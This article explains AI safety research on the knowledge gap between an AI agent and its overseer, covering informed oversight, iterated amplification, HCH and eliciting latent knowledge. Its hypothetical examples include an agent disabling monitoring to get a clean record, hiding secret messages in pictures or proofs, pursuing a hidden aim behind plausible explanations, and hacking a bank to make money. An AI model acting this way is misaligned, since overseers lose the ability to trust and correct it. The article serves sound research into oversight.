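# The knowledge gap between an AI agent and its overseer

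## What is the knowledge gap between an agent and its overseer?

In AI safety research, the knowledge gap between an AI agent and its overseer is the set of relevant facts that the agent in effect uses when it acts but that the overseer cannot use when judging the action. The gap matters because training often depends on a person or system distinguishing the agent's good actions from its bad ones.

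Suppose an agent defends a company's computer network by reading the traffic logs and occasionally closing a connection, isolating a machine or forcing a password change. It blocks a file server's upload to an outside storage provider but allows what looks like the same kind of upload from a second server. The overseer, a security engineer who has to score this decision, has every log line the agent had, including the addresses, times and byte counts. To the engineer, both uploads look like backups. The agent blocked the first because of a slight irregularity in the timing of the data packets, which in its training data tended to accompany file theft, but nothing in its output mentions this.

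If the engineer gives a low score, the agent learns to drop a pattern that works. But an engineer who gives a high score on trust would have given the same score to an agent that blocked a real backup and allowed a theft. Waiting to see whether an attack is discovered does not solve the problem, because an agent can get a clean record either by stopping attacks or by changing the monitoring so that attacks leave no trace. An engineer who cannot follow what a configuration change does cannot tell which of these the agent did.

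The *agent* is the AI system that chooses the actions. The *overseer* is the person, AI system or combination of both that evaluates them. The evaluation sets the *reward*, a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the agent so that it takes actions like the highly scored ones more often. Training therefore pushes the agent towards whatever the overseer scores well, which is good behaviour only to the extent that the overseer can recognise it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists managing the security of a large computer network among the tasks "beyond human scale", along with economic policy and scientific research. One person cannot do such a job, or take in enough of the observations to judge an agent that does it. Results over several years might show how good the decisions were, but an agent learns very slowly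 from feedback that arrives so late.

### The same data, fewer conclusions

An overseer may see less than the agent. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer has often not read the web pages the chatbot consulted. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study this situation for an AI that could disable its own off switch. Earlier theory assumed that humans know everything the AI knows. They drop this assumption, arguing that AIs might hold vast amounts of private information in many of the settings where shutdown is most worrying. Giving the overseer the missing observations would fix this kind of ignorance, at least in principle, but the engineer in the network case already has the observations.

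Or the overseer may have less computing power than the agent. The agent reads millions of log lines in the time the engineer needs to read a page. More staff, more hours or faster machines would narrow that difference.

In the strict sense, the knowledge gap is what remains when the overseer has both the data and the time to study it. A patient may stare at an X-ray for a week without finding a fracture that a radiologist can see. Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to set out the problem, tried to define what makes one reasoner better informed than another in a 2019 post, *Towards formalizing universality*. He was mainly interested in "the different inferences that agents are able to draw from the same ...".

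An overseer with enough computing power could rerun the agent's whole training and end up with an identical network. But the engineer would then only have a second opaque network, and would understand no better why the agent blocked one upload and not the other.

### Implicit knowledge

Most people can look at two towers of cards and say which is more likely to fall, but they find it much harder to explain how they know. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, uses this example alongside the sense that some piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that an acquaintance dislikes you. People can say little to defend such a judgement except that it belongs to a large set of intuitions, built up over a long time, that have mostly predicted well. Scientific theories also ultimately rest on their record of prediction, but they are usually short enough to write down, so other people can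 work through them. Christiano worries far more about the intuitions than about the theories.

Neural networks, the programs behind current AI agents, acquire something similar through their weights. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do. Large models have billions of them. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result, a procedure called gradient descent. If the rhythm of the packets helps to identify thefts, many rounds of adjustment tend to produce weights that make the output depend on that rhythm. The procedure never writes down a sentence such as "uploads with this rhythm are suspicious".

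*Implicit knowledge* is what a system relies on in its behaviour but does not state. "Knowledge" is used loosely here and implies nothing about an inner life. *Towards formalizing universality* allows several ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation, one of which is to look at how its behaviour depends on the facts. By that standard, the agent knows the upload is a theft if it would have left the connection open had the upload been a backup.

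Even if an agent can talk, asking it questions may not reveal what it knows, because using a pattern and reporting it are separate abilities, and training for the first need not produce the second. Christiano imagines a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. The model may contain a detailed picture of Alice's thoughts, because this helps it predict her words, and still have no way to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" It would need extra machinery to turn the picture into words, and training that checks only its predictions of Alice's remarks would not reward developing that machinery. The same problem arises in computer security, where anyone can check a prediction of what will appear on a screen, but it is much harder to check whether an intruder has taken over the computer behind it.

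### An overseer built from copies of the agent

An unaided person unsurprisingly falls behind a capable agent. The gap is more puzzling when the person can use copies of the agent as assistants, as many as the work needs. Christiano and colleagues call their version of this arrangement iterated amplification.

Suppose the question is whether the blocked upload was a theft. The person breaks this into subquestions. Does this server normally send data at this hour? Who controls the address at the other end? Has anyone logged in to the server from an unfamiliar place this week? Copies of the current agent answer these subquestions, and the person weighs their answers to reach a reply. *Amplification* means building a stronger question-answerer by letting a person, or a model in that role, consult many copies of an agent in this way. The paper writes the result as Amplify^H(X), where H is the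 human and X is the agent.

The amplified system is slow and expensive, so the next step, called *distillation*, trains a single faster model to do its work. The new model may learn to reproduce the amplified system's answers, as in the 2018 paper, or to propose actions that the amplified system approves. In both cases, the amplified system is the overseer. The improved model then replaces the old one as the person's assistant, which makes the next amplified system stronger, and the cycle repeats.

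In the paper's account, the agent begins by answering at random, so its subanswers are useless. The person can handle some easy questions alone, and the agent learns to copy those answers. Once the agent gets the easy questions right, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the range of questions they can handle grows. To save the person time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data. OpenAI, where the work took place, described the same process in terms of task size. People break a somewhat larger task into pieces that the existing system can solve, and the solutions then train the system to do the larger task without human help.

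Iterated amplification was supposed to keep the overseer ahead because the overseer is always a team made of the current agent plus a person, and a team should beat any one of its members if they can work together. Christiano and colleagues expect the overseer to stay "modestly smarter" than the agent as the agent keeps catching up. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a similar loop can work. Its network suggested moves, a search used the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. But the rules of Go determine who won, while iterated amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the agent's answers.

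Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the person's place. In one, the agent sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after up to 64 shuffles. That question can be split into finding where the item goes after 32 shuffles and then where that position goes after another 32. The agents learned all five tasks almost as quickly as agents trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results are decent evidence that the cycle is stable. They are not evidence that people can break down real tasks, as the paper acknowledges. The experiments could also hardly have exposed a knowledge gap, because the hand-written rules lead to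 the right answer whenever the subanswers are right.

If the cycle ran for long enough without error, the agent would come to approximate an enormous team of copies of the person. The idealised form of that team is *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it through an imaginary person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree in which subquestions pass down and answers pass up. Vaniver, a commenter, pointed out that this gets results if Hugh answers what he can and splits up what he can't, but that if he passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and never produces an answer.

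No one knows how much such a tree could do. Another commenter asked about one with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and may ask the level below ten questions, for a total of just over a billion person-days. paulfchristiano thought it might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, depending on the person, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is not long enough even to become fluent in calculus. In effect, they disagreed about whether many people who each work for only a day can together reach an understanding that takes one person years to absorb.

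The overseer could fall behind for a related reason. Copies of the agent answer the questions that the person thinks to ask, and their answers may never reveal implicit knowledge. For example, a network that reacts to a rhythm in raw packet data may not produce useful answers about a written summary of the packets, or about one small slice of them. Christiano and colleagues observe that distillation may also produce an agent that solves a task quite differently from the human decomposition, with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They welcome this because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient. But it is also a hazard for the overseer, since the new agent may act on regularities that none of the older copies can put into words. *Informed oversight* is the problem of ensuring that the overseer knows everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action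 is, and a larger team does not automatically solve it.

An overseer in this position can always give low scores to whatever it does not understand, but doing so sacrifices *competitiveness*, the requirement that a safe training method cost little more, and perform little worse, than the unsafe method it replaces. A network-defence agent that may act only on reasons its overseer can follow will miss attacks that a less constrained rival catches, and companies under attack will be tempted to buy the rival. Christiano compares this to a company run entirely on A/B tests of easily checked metrics, which would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill because the metrics measured neither. The overseer's running costs also matter, but they are easier to contain. An overseer ten times as expensive as the agent is affordable if it evaluates far fewer than a tenth of the agent's actions.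 Christiano said he did not know whether practical versions of HCH could match the raw ability of the learning algorithms inside them. He guessed that a version trained by reward probably could, and that one trained to predict a person's answers probably could not.

### How the problem took shape

The idea grew out of Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after long thought. Such an agent needs a very capable overseer, and Christiano suggested producing one by bootstrapping, with a weak agent helping the overseer supervise a stronger one. The post on HCH first appeared in January 2016, and that same year Christiano and others identified informed oversight as a serious obstacle to the plan. Posts on universality followed in 2019, after the 2018 experiments. A question-answerer is universal if it is at least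 as well informed as any computation up to a given size. In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu approached the gap from the agent's side in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They considered a model that predicts camera footage and in effect knows that the cameras will show a false picture, and asked how to get such a model to report what it knows.

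## Why can a stronger overseer still miss what the agent knows?

Christiano posed the informed oversight problem in March 2016 in terms of a single decision. An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. In the network example, x would be the traffic logs and y the choice to block an upload. The output has a true value U(x, y), which nobody can observe directly. An overseer B studies x and y and estimates that value as B(x, y), and training adjusts A to maximize this estimate. B may be far more capable than A and spend far longer on each case. The problem is to build B so that A's best way to get a high estimate is to make U(x, y) high.

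### Why knowing more would be enough

An overseer can make mistakes and still train an agent well, as long as the agent cannot predict the mistakes. Suppose the overseer knows everything the agent knows about two possible outputs, and more. If the agent has reason to think the first output is better, the overseer has the same reason and takes it into account when scoring. The overseer's extra information may lead it to score the second output higher, but the agent cannot predict that. The agent's best guess about an output's value is therefore also its best guess about the score.

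The argument has a short mathematical form. Write I_A for A's information and I_B for B's, and let B's score be the value it expects given what it knows, E[U | I_B]. If I_B contains everything in I_A, the law of iterated expectations gives

E[B(x, y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(x, y) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U(x, y) | I_A].

The left side is the score A should expect, and the right side is the value A should expect. They are equal for every y, so the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value. *Informed oversight*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI, calls a score with this property an "efficient estimate". Christiano argued in 2019 that a universal overseer's score would have this property.

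Being smarter does not guarantee that B meets this condition, because the computation that produced y is also evidence about y, and B did not carry it out. While working towards y, A may notice something that B never looks for. B may draw many conclusions from x and y that A cannot, and still miss what A noticed. In the notation above, I_B is then larger than I_A without containing it, and the second equals sign no longer holds.

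### The copied painting

Christiano gives the example of an agent that is asked to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one and changes a few details. The agent needs only one earlier picture to do this, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it isn't a copy.

Suppose 95 in 100 pictures of this kind are original. A careful overseer who finds no match for a picture gives it 0.95, which is a fair score on average. But the agent copied this picture from a particular painting, so it in effect knows the picture is worth nothing, and it can still expect 0.95. An original picture would have taken more work and received the same score. If the overseer becomes suspicious and lowers every score to 0.2, copied and original pictures still score the same.

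Sometimes the overseer can easily recover the missing fact. If the agent looked up the painting in an external memory, a log of its lookups would reveal the copying. But the agent may have memorised the painting in its weights during training, and then there is no lookup to log.

Replacing the scores with examples does not help much either. In one form of imitation training, a second network, the discriminator, guesses whether a picture came from the agent or from a more capable artist, and the agent is rewarded when its picture is mistaken for the artist's. The discriminator has to tell original work from copies, which is as hard for it as for the overseer. It also cannot examine the agent's internal workings, because it is not supposed to be told which of the two made the picture. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the artist's goal from the artist's behaviour and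 turns it into a reward function. But if that function scores the agent's finished pictures, it is also an overseer, and it has no more information about where they came from.

### A model with an oracle

Searching all the pictures in the painting example would require a fast enough overseer, and Christiano's toy model shows how large such a search can get. The model uses an oracle O, a black box that takes a string of bits and returns another string. Apart from one built-in regularity, its outputs look random, so the only way to learn an output is to query the oracle. This lets us measure work by counting queries.

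The input x is a short string, say 10 bits. The agent has to find a string y, ten times as long, such that O(y) begins with x, which gives U(x, y) = 1. An honest agent tries random 100-bit strings until one works. Each has a 1 in 2^10 chance, so the search takes about a thousand queries to O.

The built-in regularity lets the agent cheat with a single query. The agent picks any 80-bit string z, appends x twice, and asks the oracle for O(zxx). If it submits the answer as y, then O(y) begins with x, just as it would after an honest search. But under the rules of the model, a y made this way is worth 0.

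B can confirm with a single query that O(y) begins with x. To find out whether y is a cheat, B has to search 2^80 candidates (about 10^24) for a z that produces y. Trying them all at a billion queries a second would take about 38 million years. An overseer with 2^30 queries has a million times as many as an honest agent and a billion times as many as a cheating one, but its chance of finding the right z is about one in a million billion. If someone gives B the string z, however, B can confirm the cheat with one query by checking that O(zxx) is y.

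B can learn very little about y's value from the string alone. About 2^90 of the 2^100 possible strings pass the test by chance, while at most 2^80 come from the shortcut, so an honest searcher will find a worthless string only about once in a thousand successes. B should therefore score y close to 1 if it thinks A searches honestly and at 0 if it thinks A cheats. Since B must give identical strings identical scores, training cannot favour the honest method, and any pressure on A to save computation favours the shortcut.

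Christiano planted the shortcut in his model and declared its results worthless, so the model doesn't show how often real tasks look like this. But it does prove that no general rule of the form "give the overseer a million times more computing power" can work. It also resembles some less arbitrary cases. Arbital describes an agent that should produce pictures of cats with no secret messages in them. A well-hidden message leaves the picture looking the same to anyone without the key, so the overseer has to give both kinds of picture the same score. Here the difference matters in practice, because whoever has the key can act on the message.

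The article also describes an agent that solves a large Sudoku and hands in only some of the squares. The overseer may be able to find its own solutions, but most of them disagree with the agent's squares, so it cannot tell whether those squares belong to any complete solution. A commenter pointed out that this is much less of a problem than the cat pictures. An honest Sudoku agent can prove that its squares are part of a solution by showing the rest of the grid, and the overseer can easily reward it for doing so. With the cat pictures, the key that decodes the message is a short proof that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is good. The oracle model is similar, since z can be used to prove that an agent did something wrong, but nothing of similar length can prove that it didn't. Rewarding the agent for explanations has the same problem, because the most useful explanation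 would often lower the agent's own score.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a solution for cases where people can describe a set of possible pieces of "advice", at least one of which would always expose the concealment. The overseer tries one piece at random and penalizes the agent heavily if it reveals a cheat. In the oracle model, the set could be all 80-bit strings, since one of them must be z. A random string would catch a cheat about once in 2^80 attempts, so the penalty would have to be about 10^24 times as large as the reward for passing to outweigh it. The agent would also have to model this altered reward correctly, which may be hard, and allow for a penalty it had never received in training. Saunders lists estimating the chance of detection, and describing a suitable set of advice for more general tasks, among the problems still to solve.

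A simpler remedy would be to give B a record of A's work. In the oracle model, the record is a list of queries that includes the string zxx. B can then use what A used, so the argument from better information holds again. But Arbital notes that B has to understand something about how A thinks to use such a record. For a neural network, the record is a very long list of multiplications and additions, with nothing labeled z.

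### Refusing what nobody understands

An overseer who cannot judge an output still has to score it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that designs a particle accelerator and defends the design with a physics argument its overseers cannot understand. They can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse. But a policy of refusing whatever they cannot understand means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

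Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, asked Christiano in an online exchange why the overseer could not give low approval to any action whose rationale it did not understand. Dai thought this might be good enough. It would limit the agent to the overseer's level at first, but amplification would later raise that level.

Christiano answered with the example of an action X that works well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover. He suspected that much of intelligent behaviour relies on such regularities. An overseer that demands reasons will not allow X until amplification has made the overseer much more capable. By then, the agent could have learned a more sophisticated action Y, which works for reasons that are even harder to discover. On this view, the overseer may never catch up with the agent, and the agent forgoes its most advanced abilities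 at every stage.

Dai then suggested a looser standard. The overseer could approve X if it had seen X work before, even if it could not explain why X is good. Christiano replied that this brings back the original danger, because X may only have appeared to work. For example, a network-defence agent could get a clean record by disabling the monitoring. An AI whose job is to acquire resources could likewise convince its owner that they are rich when they are not.

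Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" was a clear instruction. Any real action has many consequences, and the overseer understands only some of them. It has no list of the ones it doesn't understand, so it cannot tell which actions it fully understands. To penalise a bad action, the overseer has to detect what is bad about it, which is the ability it lacked in the first place.

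A good record on statements people can check is limited evidence about statements they can't. Christiano contrasted the hypothesis that a process produces true statements with the hypothesis that it does so only when people can check them. Both predict the same clean record, so an observer can prefer the first only if it was more plausible to begin with. Dai worried that the second might keep a probability of nearly 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Much lower probabilities would also be a problem, because if each judgement is 99% likely to be sound, and they are independent, a hundred of them will all be sound only about 37% of the time. Christiano questioned the 50% figure, and added that a process that is reliable only when people can check it becomes catastrophic only if it is also working to make the system fail.

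Dai asked where the agent's advantage comes from, given that the overseer sees the same things and has more computing power. Dai guessed that it was a kind of memory. The agent has learned from its past training data, while the overseer starts fresh on each decision, so perhaps the overseer should have access to the data too. Christiano agreed that the overseer could study the data, and said this was a reason to think informed oversight might be possible. But the agent has already learned a great deal from the data through gradient descent, and there is no guarantee that the overseer would find all of it by studying the data explicitly.

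Dai asked whether the overseer could instead consider how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. He conceded that it would sometimes approve an action with bad side effects, but argued that anyone who makes decisions does the same. Christiano thought the cases differed because people usually work out a sophisticated plan by understanding why it should succeed. The exceptions are people who find a plan by luck or through a very powerful search, and Christiano thought such searches were frightening for the same reason as the agent.

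Dai was not fully satisfied, because Christiano had also said that the overseer must sometimes reason that "stuff like X" has turned out well in the past, since giving up that kind of reasoning would reduce performance too much. Dai pointed out that, in that case, people who make their own decisions run the same risk. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try various defences, happen on one that fools the detector, and keep using it because the alarms have stopped. This is a good objection because it shows that the danger arises wherever someone selects actions by an imperfect sign of success, even without a separate agent, let alone a malicious one. Training does this on a larger scale. It may try millions of defences where a person would try a dozen, and it will reliably find a way to fool the detector if one is within reach.

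Another participant in the exchange imagined an agent with a hidden aim. It searches all possible plans for one that serves this aim and also looks good to the overseer, then submits it with a plausible explanation. Dai replied that training should gradually remove the aim, because a similar agent that cared a little more about looking good and a little less about the aim would score slightly higher. The answer was that this holds in theory, but that reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards in this way, does not guarantee finding the best agent. Dai worried instead that too much pressure to look good would lead the agent to exploit flaws in the overseer's evaluation.

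Dai also asked whether it would be safer to avoid rewards and train the agent to copy the amplified overseer's answers. Christiano agreed that this would remove the need for an informed overseer to set rewards. But a network trained to imitate could still develop sophisticated reasoning of its own that leads it to misbehave in unusual situations, and the overseer would need to know what the network knows to catch this. He also expected imitation to be uncompetitive unless reinforcement learning added nothing.

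An example from his 2016 writing on rewards shows one way imitation can fall short. An expert stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. A clumsier agent working at the same speed knocks the tower over every time, and would do better to go slowly. But the expert never goes slowly, so an agent trained to imitate the expert is more likely to learn to stack quickly and fail, which the expert does 1% of the time. A reward for towers that stay up would let the agent discover the slower method.

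The case against refusing rests heavily on competition. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano says that the pressure to develop AI is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, people could ignore their rivals and hold back each system until they understood it. In reality, those who go faster tend to end up with a larger share of the resources. Even without rivals, many people would use AI as soon as it was practical, because they want to be richer next year. He guesses that the problem would then be perhaps a third as large. So Dai's cautious overseer is a real option for anyone who can bear the loss, and how many can depends on laws and agreements as well as on technique.

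### When the gap does no harm

If the overseer can measure an output's value directly, it does not need to know how the agent found that output. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by reading the rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how the solver filled them in.

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case where an overseer can score an agent's work without knowing everything the agent knows. In a proof language such as Lean, people write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If an AI agent writes the proof, the overseer doesn't need to know why it tried one lemma before another, or what regularities in its weights suggested that lemma. If U(x, y) is 1 when y is a valid proof of x and 0 otherwise, the checker computes U exactly.

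The guarantee covers only the statement that the program checks. People still have to read the formal version of the theorem and make sure it means what they intended. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. It is much harder to state formally that a change to a company's network will not help an intruder. Like the cat pictures, a valid proof could also carry a secret message, hidden in its variable names, and the checker would still accept it. The message would not make the proof invalid, but it would matter to an overseer who cared about more than whether the theorem is true.

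Most outputs can be checked only in part. The engineer in the network case can quickly test whether staff can still reach the payroll server after the agent blocks a connection. But the engineer cannot test whether the blocked upload was a theft, and most of the decision's value depends on that. Good scores on keeping the server reachable are weak evidence that the agent identifies thefts correctly.

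There may also be no gap, because the agent has learned nothing that its overseer doesn't already know. Dai had asked whether informed oversight amounts to reverse-engineering the whole agent, which might take as much work as writing the program by hand. Christiano thought it required less, because the overseer needs the facts that the model in effect knows but can leave much of its machinery unexplained. His example was linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. He said that it probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running it is far easier than fitting the line by hand.

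## Why might the gap grow as the agent gets larger, and does it?

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and anyone who fits one can say what both mean. A large neural network has perhaps a trillion, and nobody can say what most of them do. Somewhere between these extremes, the user stops knowing what the model knows. The gap keeps widening as agents grow only if they learn useful patterns faster than the overseer can find them, and the overseer's tools also get better as AI improves.

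### What training leaves in the weights

Suppose the network-defence agent trains on ten million past uploads. It can then judge a new upload in a fraction of a second, using weights that all ten million helped to set. The overseer starts every judgement from the same state: the engineer's education, some written instructions and the current version of the assistant. It then works in explicit steps, asking a question, reading the answer and deciding what to ask next. It can use a pattern that appears only across thousands of uploads if somebody has already written it down or thinks to look for it.

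A larger network can store more of these regularities. A small one has to use its weights for common patterns, which the engineer has probably noticed too. With more weights and more data, the network can also learn patterns that help with one upload in a hundred thousand. An engineer who examines a few thousand uploads in a career may never see an example.

The overseer could keep notes on facts it was missing. In an online discussion of amplification, one participant imagined an overseer that does not know a vase is breakable. Someone answering one of its subquestions looks up the vase in a shared database, finds nothing and carries on. After the vase breaks, the overseer works out which fact would have prevented the accident and adds it to the database, so that the next lookup returns a warning.

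It is hard to work out which fact was missing. A tree of questions has no equivalent of gradient descent, which corrects all of a network's weights at once. Wei Dai gave the example of an ambiguous sentence that the tree translates wrongly. One large branch of subquestions estimated how likely one meaning was, another branch did the same for the other meaning, and any answer in either branch may have determined which meaning the tree chose.

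The other participant suggested tracing the error backwards. The overseer would start from the final translation, ask how each subanswer would have to change to correct it, and then ask the same question one level down. One such pass takes about as much work as running the tree. But Dai noted that several changes might each fix the translation, and the participant conceded that trying out combinations of them could take exponentially long.

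Christiano expected to add the failed case to a store of experience rather than repair trees in this way. He would rely on the procedure that consults the store, with the aim of making fewer errors than a conventionally trained agent. The procedure's task is hard, because a record of ten million uploads helps an overseer only if it can tell which of them matter to the current one.

### What copies of the agent can tell each other

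An overseer made of copies of the agent seems to escape this problem, because every copy carries the agent's weights. But the copies communicate in text, and text is a narrow channel. Take some invented numbers. The overseer calls the agent 1,000 times to judge one action, and each call involves 10,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2^16, each token carries at most 16 bits. All the messages together then carry at most

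1,000 × 10,000 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^8 bits,

or about 20 megabytes. If the agent has a trillion weights of 8 bits each, they take up 8 × 10^12 bits, or a terabyte, which is 50,000 times as much. The overseer has made a thousand calls where the agent may have needed one, and the messages still have room for only a fifty-thousandth of what the weights can hold.

This comparison makes the overseer's position look worse than it is, because only knowledge that bears on the action matters. To judge the blocked upload, the engineer needs to know about the odd rhythm and its link with theft, which takes one sentence to explain. A short answer can also draw on all the weights. When a copy reads the raw packet data and replies "theft", it uses the whole network to produce that word. So 20 megabytes is probably plenty for the relevant facts, but the overseer still has to know what to ask.

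Questioning the agent also takes more compute as it grows. If the agent becomes ten times as large and the overseer still makes 1,000 calls, the messages can carry only a tenth as large a share of what the weights can hold. Keeping the share constant would take 10,000 calls, and in a network that uses every weight on each call, each one would take about ten times as much compute. The overseer's compute would then rise a hundredfold, while the agent's compute per action would rise tenfold. The overseer doesn't need a constant share if the relevant facts stay few and easy to ask about. But if they become more numerous as the agent grows, the compute needed to find them can rise much faster than the compute needed to run the agent.

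Some versions of amplification deliberately make the messages much shorter, because a long text might mislead or manipulate its reader. Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks until each person saw only a very small input. He accepted that this would produce an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries. Picking one query out of a billion takes about 30 bits, since 2^30 is just over a billion, and two of the tokens above hold more than that.

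### Skills that a split task loses

Dai used translation to show what such an overseer would lose. A fluent translator can translate a sentence well without being able to explain how. Dai compared this skill to information in the deep layers of a network, which the network can use only when it receives the kind of input it trained on, in this case a whole sentence with its context. A translator who sees only the word "bank" can list its meanings but cannot tell which one applies. Translators who work on very small pieces of text therefore cannot use much of what they know.

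Dai could think of only one way for such a system to match the best machine translators of the time. The people in the tree would have to do a translation network's arithmetic by hand, each acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring everything they knew about either language.

Christiano thought a more natural breakdown would work. The tree would turn the text into a representation of its meaning, then turn that representation into the other language. Finding what a phrase means might involve checking whether it is an idiom or which grammatical rule could have produced it, and looking up similar phrases in a database of sentences. Dai asked for a demonstration on a sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still, which he had chosen for its subtle ambiguity. Christiano sketched a procedure that would split the sentence in two at every possible point, find the likely meanings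 of each part, and judge how plausible each combination was. He said that finding the other meaning Dai had in mind would take a much deeper tree.

Dai replied that the explicit route might be harder to learn than the skill itself. Machine learning could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences. Christiano's tree in effect does linguistics, and as far as Dai knew, machine learning could not learn to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that ability. If other skills are like this, a system that has to work through an explicit version of each one will lag behind a system that learns them directly. Christiano agreed that this was a general limit on amplification, which works only if the full set of subtasks is not much harder to learn than the task itself.

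Dai then suggested that predicting some property of a molecule is a task that breaks this limit. A network can learn to do this from measured examples. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would split the task into the steps of a simulation, which seem much harder to learn than the property. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would have to invent it. Christiano answered that the overseer needs only the structure that lets the ordinary network make its prediction, which may be far simpler than a simulation. He granted that this structure will sometimes be a rule that predicts well for no reason anyone can find. People would then need a separate argument that relying on the rule is safe.

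Dai asked why the overseer should not just train an extra network on the measurements and consult it. Christiano said the overseer might end up doing that, but that amplification probably has to reproduce or check most of the work a network does implicitly, because informed oversight depends on it. An overseer that consults a molecule-predicting network knows the predicted property, but not what else the network has learned that affects how much to trust the prediction.

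Dai's larger worry was that people's sense of how to be helpful may be as hard to break into parts as translation. People understand a request by forming a picture of whoever made it, and they don't know how they do this. An overseer without this skill would take ambiguous requests literally and not notice the ambiguity. Dai imagined asking an AI to make some money and the AI hacking into a bank because it did not know he would object.

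Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence, not a sign that the system was working against its user, and thought a capable system would probably avoid it. He hoped to start from a simple core of reasoning that was safe to enlarge and would gain such skills as it grew. Another participant suggested training the people in the tree extensively beforehand, with manuals and practice on tricky cases, since the limit on what they read applies only while they answer questions. That would give the overseer more knowledge at the start, but only knowledge that people can teach.

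### When learning is cheaper than explaining

Dai pointed out that if linguists are missing a concept or have one wrong, every person in the tree will make the same mistake, and running several copies won't help. A translation network doesn't depend on the linguists. Christiano agreed that the network learns without relying on scientific research, and said that an amplified system should use the same mechanism. He thought this would take some trial and error, which people should treat with caution. His example was a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a closed box. Someone who can observe only the inputs and outputs will eventually have to guess and check.

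In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues base an argument about computation on this difference. They use "doing science" to mean all the ways people improve their picture of the world, from reading and discussion to experiments, and they assume that AI assistants can speed all of this up and report the results honestly. Even then, science works differently from gradient descent, because people change their minds in response to arguments and observations they can follow. There is no particular reason for both to need the same amount of computation to reach a given piece of knowledge, and science may need less than gradient descent for some facts and more for others.

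Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into. If one team trained a more powerful successor and another trained a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein takes its shape, they think it very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to predict how living systems behave, and people may understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

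Higher costs matter because a safe method has to stay competitive. Suppose training an agent costs $1 billion and explaining everything it learned would cost $10 billion. An overseer with a tenth of the training budget could then pay for a hundredth of the explanation. If the cost of explaining rises faster than the cost of training, that fraction shrinks as agents grow. The 2021 report makes a plausible case that explanation can cost more than training, but it measures neither cost.

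Explaining a finished network may also take much less work than discovering the same facts independently, because people can examine how the network reaches its predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our universe. Working out the rules from inside might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, while matching parts of the code to familiar objects might take only a few years.

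### Does the supervisor improve too?

An overseer made of AI systems also improves as the agent grows. Christiano made this point in December 2022, in a written debate with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI alignment company.

Alfour described a planning AI and a supervising AI. The supervisor, working with people, can judge plans that reach one day into the future, and the planner learns to avoid bad ones. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a bad long-term plan, which the supervisor and the people approve. Christiano asked how the planner had acquired this ability, given that it had never carried out a plan lasting years. It might reason deductively, or it might have learned a procedure that works over a few steps and still works over many. Whatever the answer was, he said he would try to explain why the same mechanism could apply to the supervisor.

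In the simple version they discussed, both AIs share one network. Most of the network works out what is going on, and two small output parts, called *heads*, use the result. One head proposes plans, and the other answers questions about what the plans would do. People consult the answering head when they score both heads. The two heads learn from the same data, including the results of any experiments. Alfour suggested that a planner might learn by experimenting in the world, for example by finding teaching methods online and testing them until the tenth one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would learn from the same trials.

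This is a strong reply to the argument from memory, since the supervisor shares most of the planner's weights and all of its training data. It also avoids the limit on how much text can convey, because a head reads the network's internal numbers directly. But the answering head may not use all the information available to it. Christiano said his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan and the supervisor does not use it when answering questions. He argued that a head that reports the planner's implicit beliefs is always available to gradient descent, which will produce a different head only if that head scores better. The weakness in this argument is that people set the scores, and they may score an answer just as highly if it matches what they would have concluded anyway. This problem is the central difficulty of the 2021 report.

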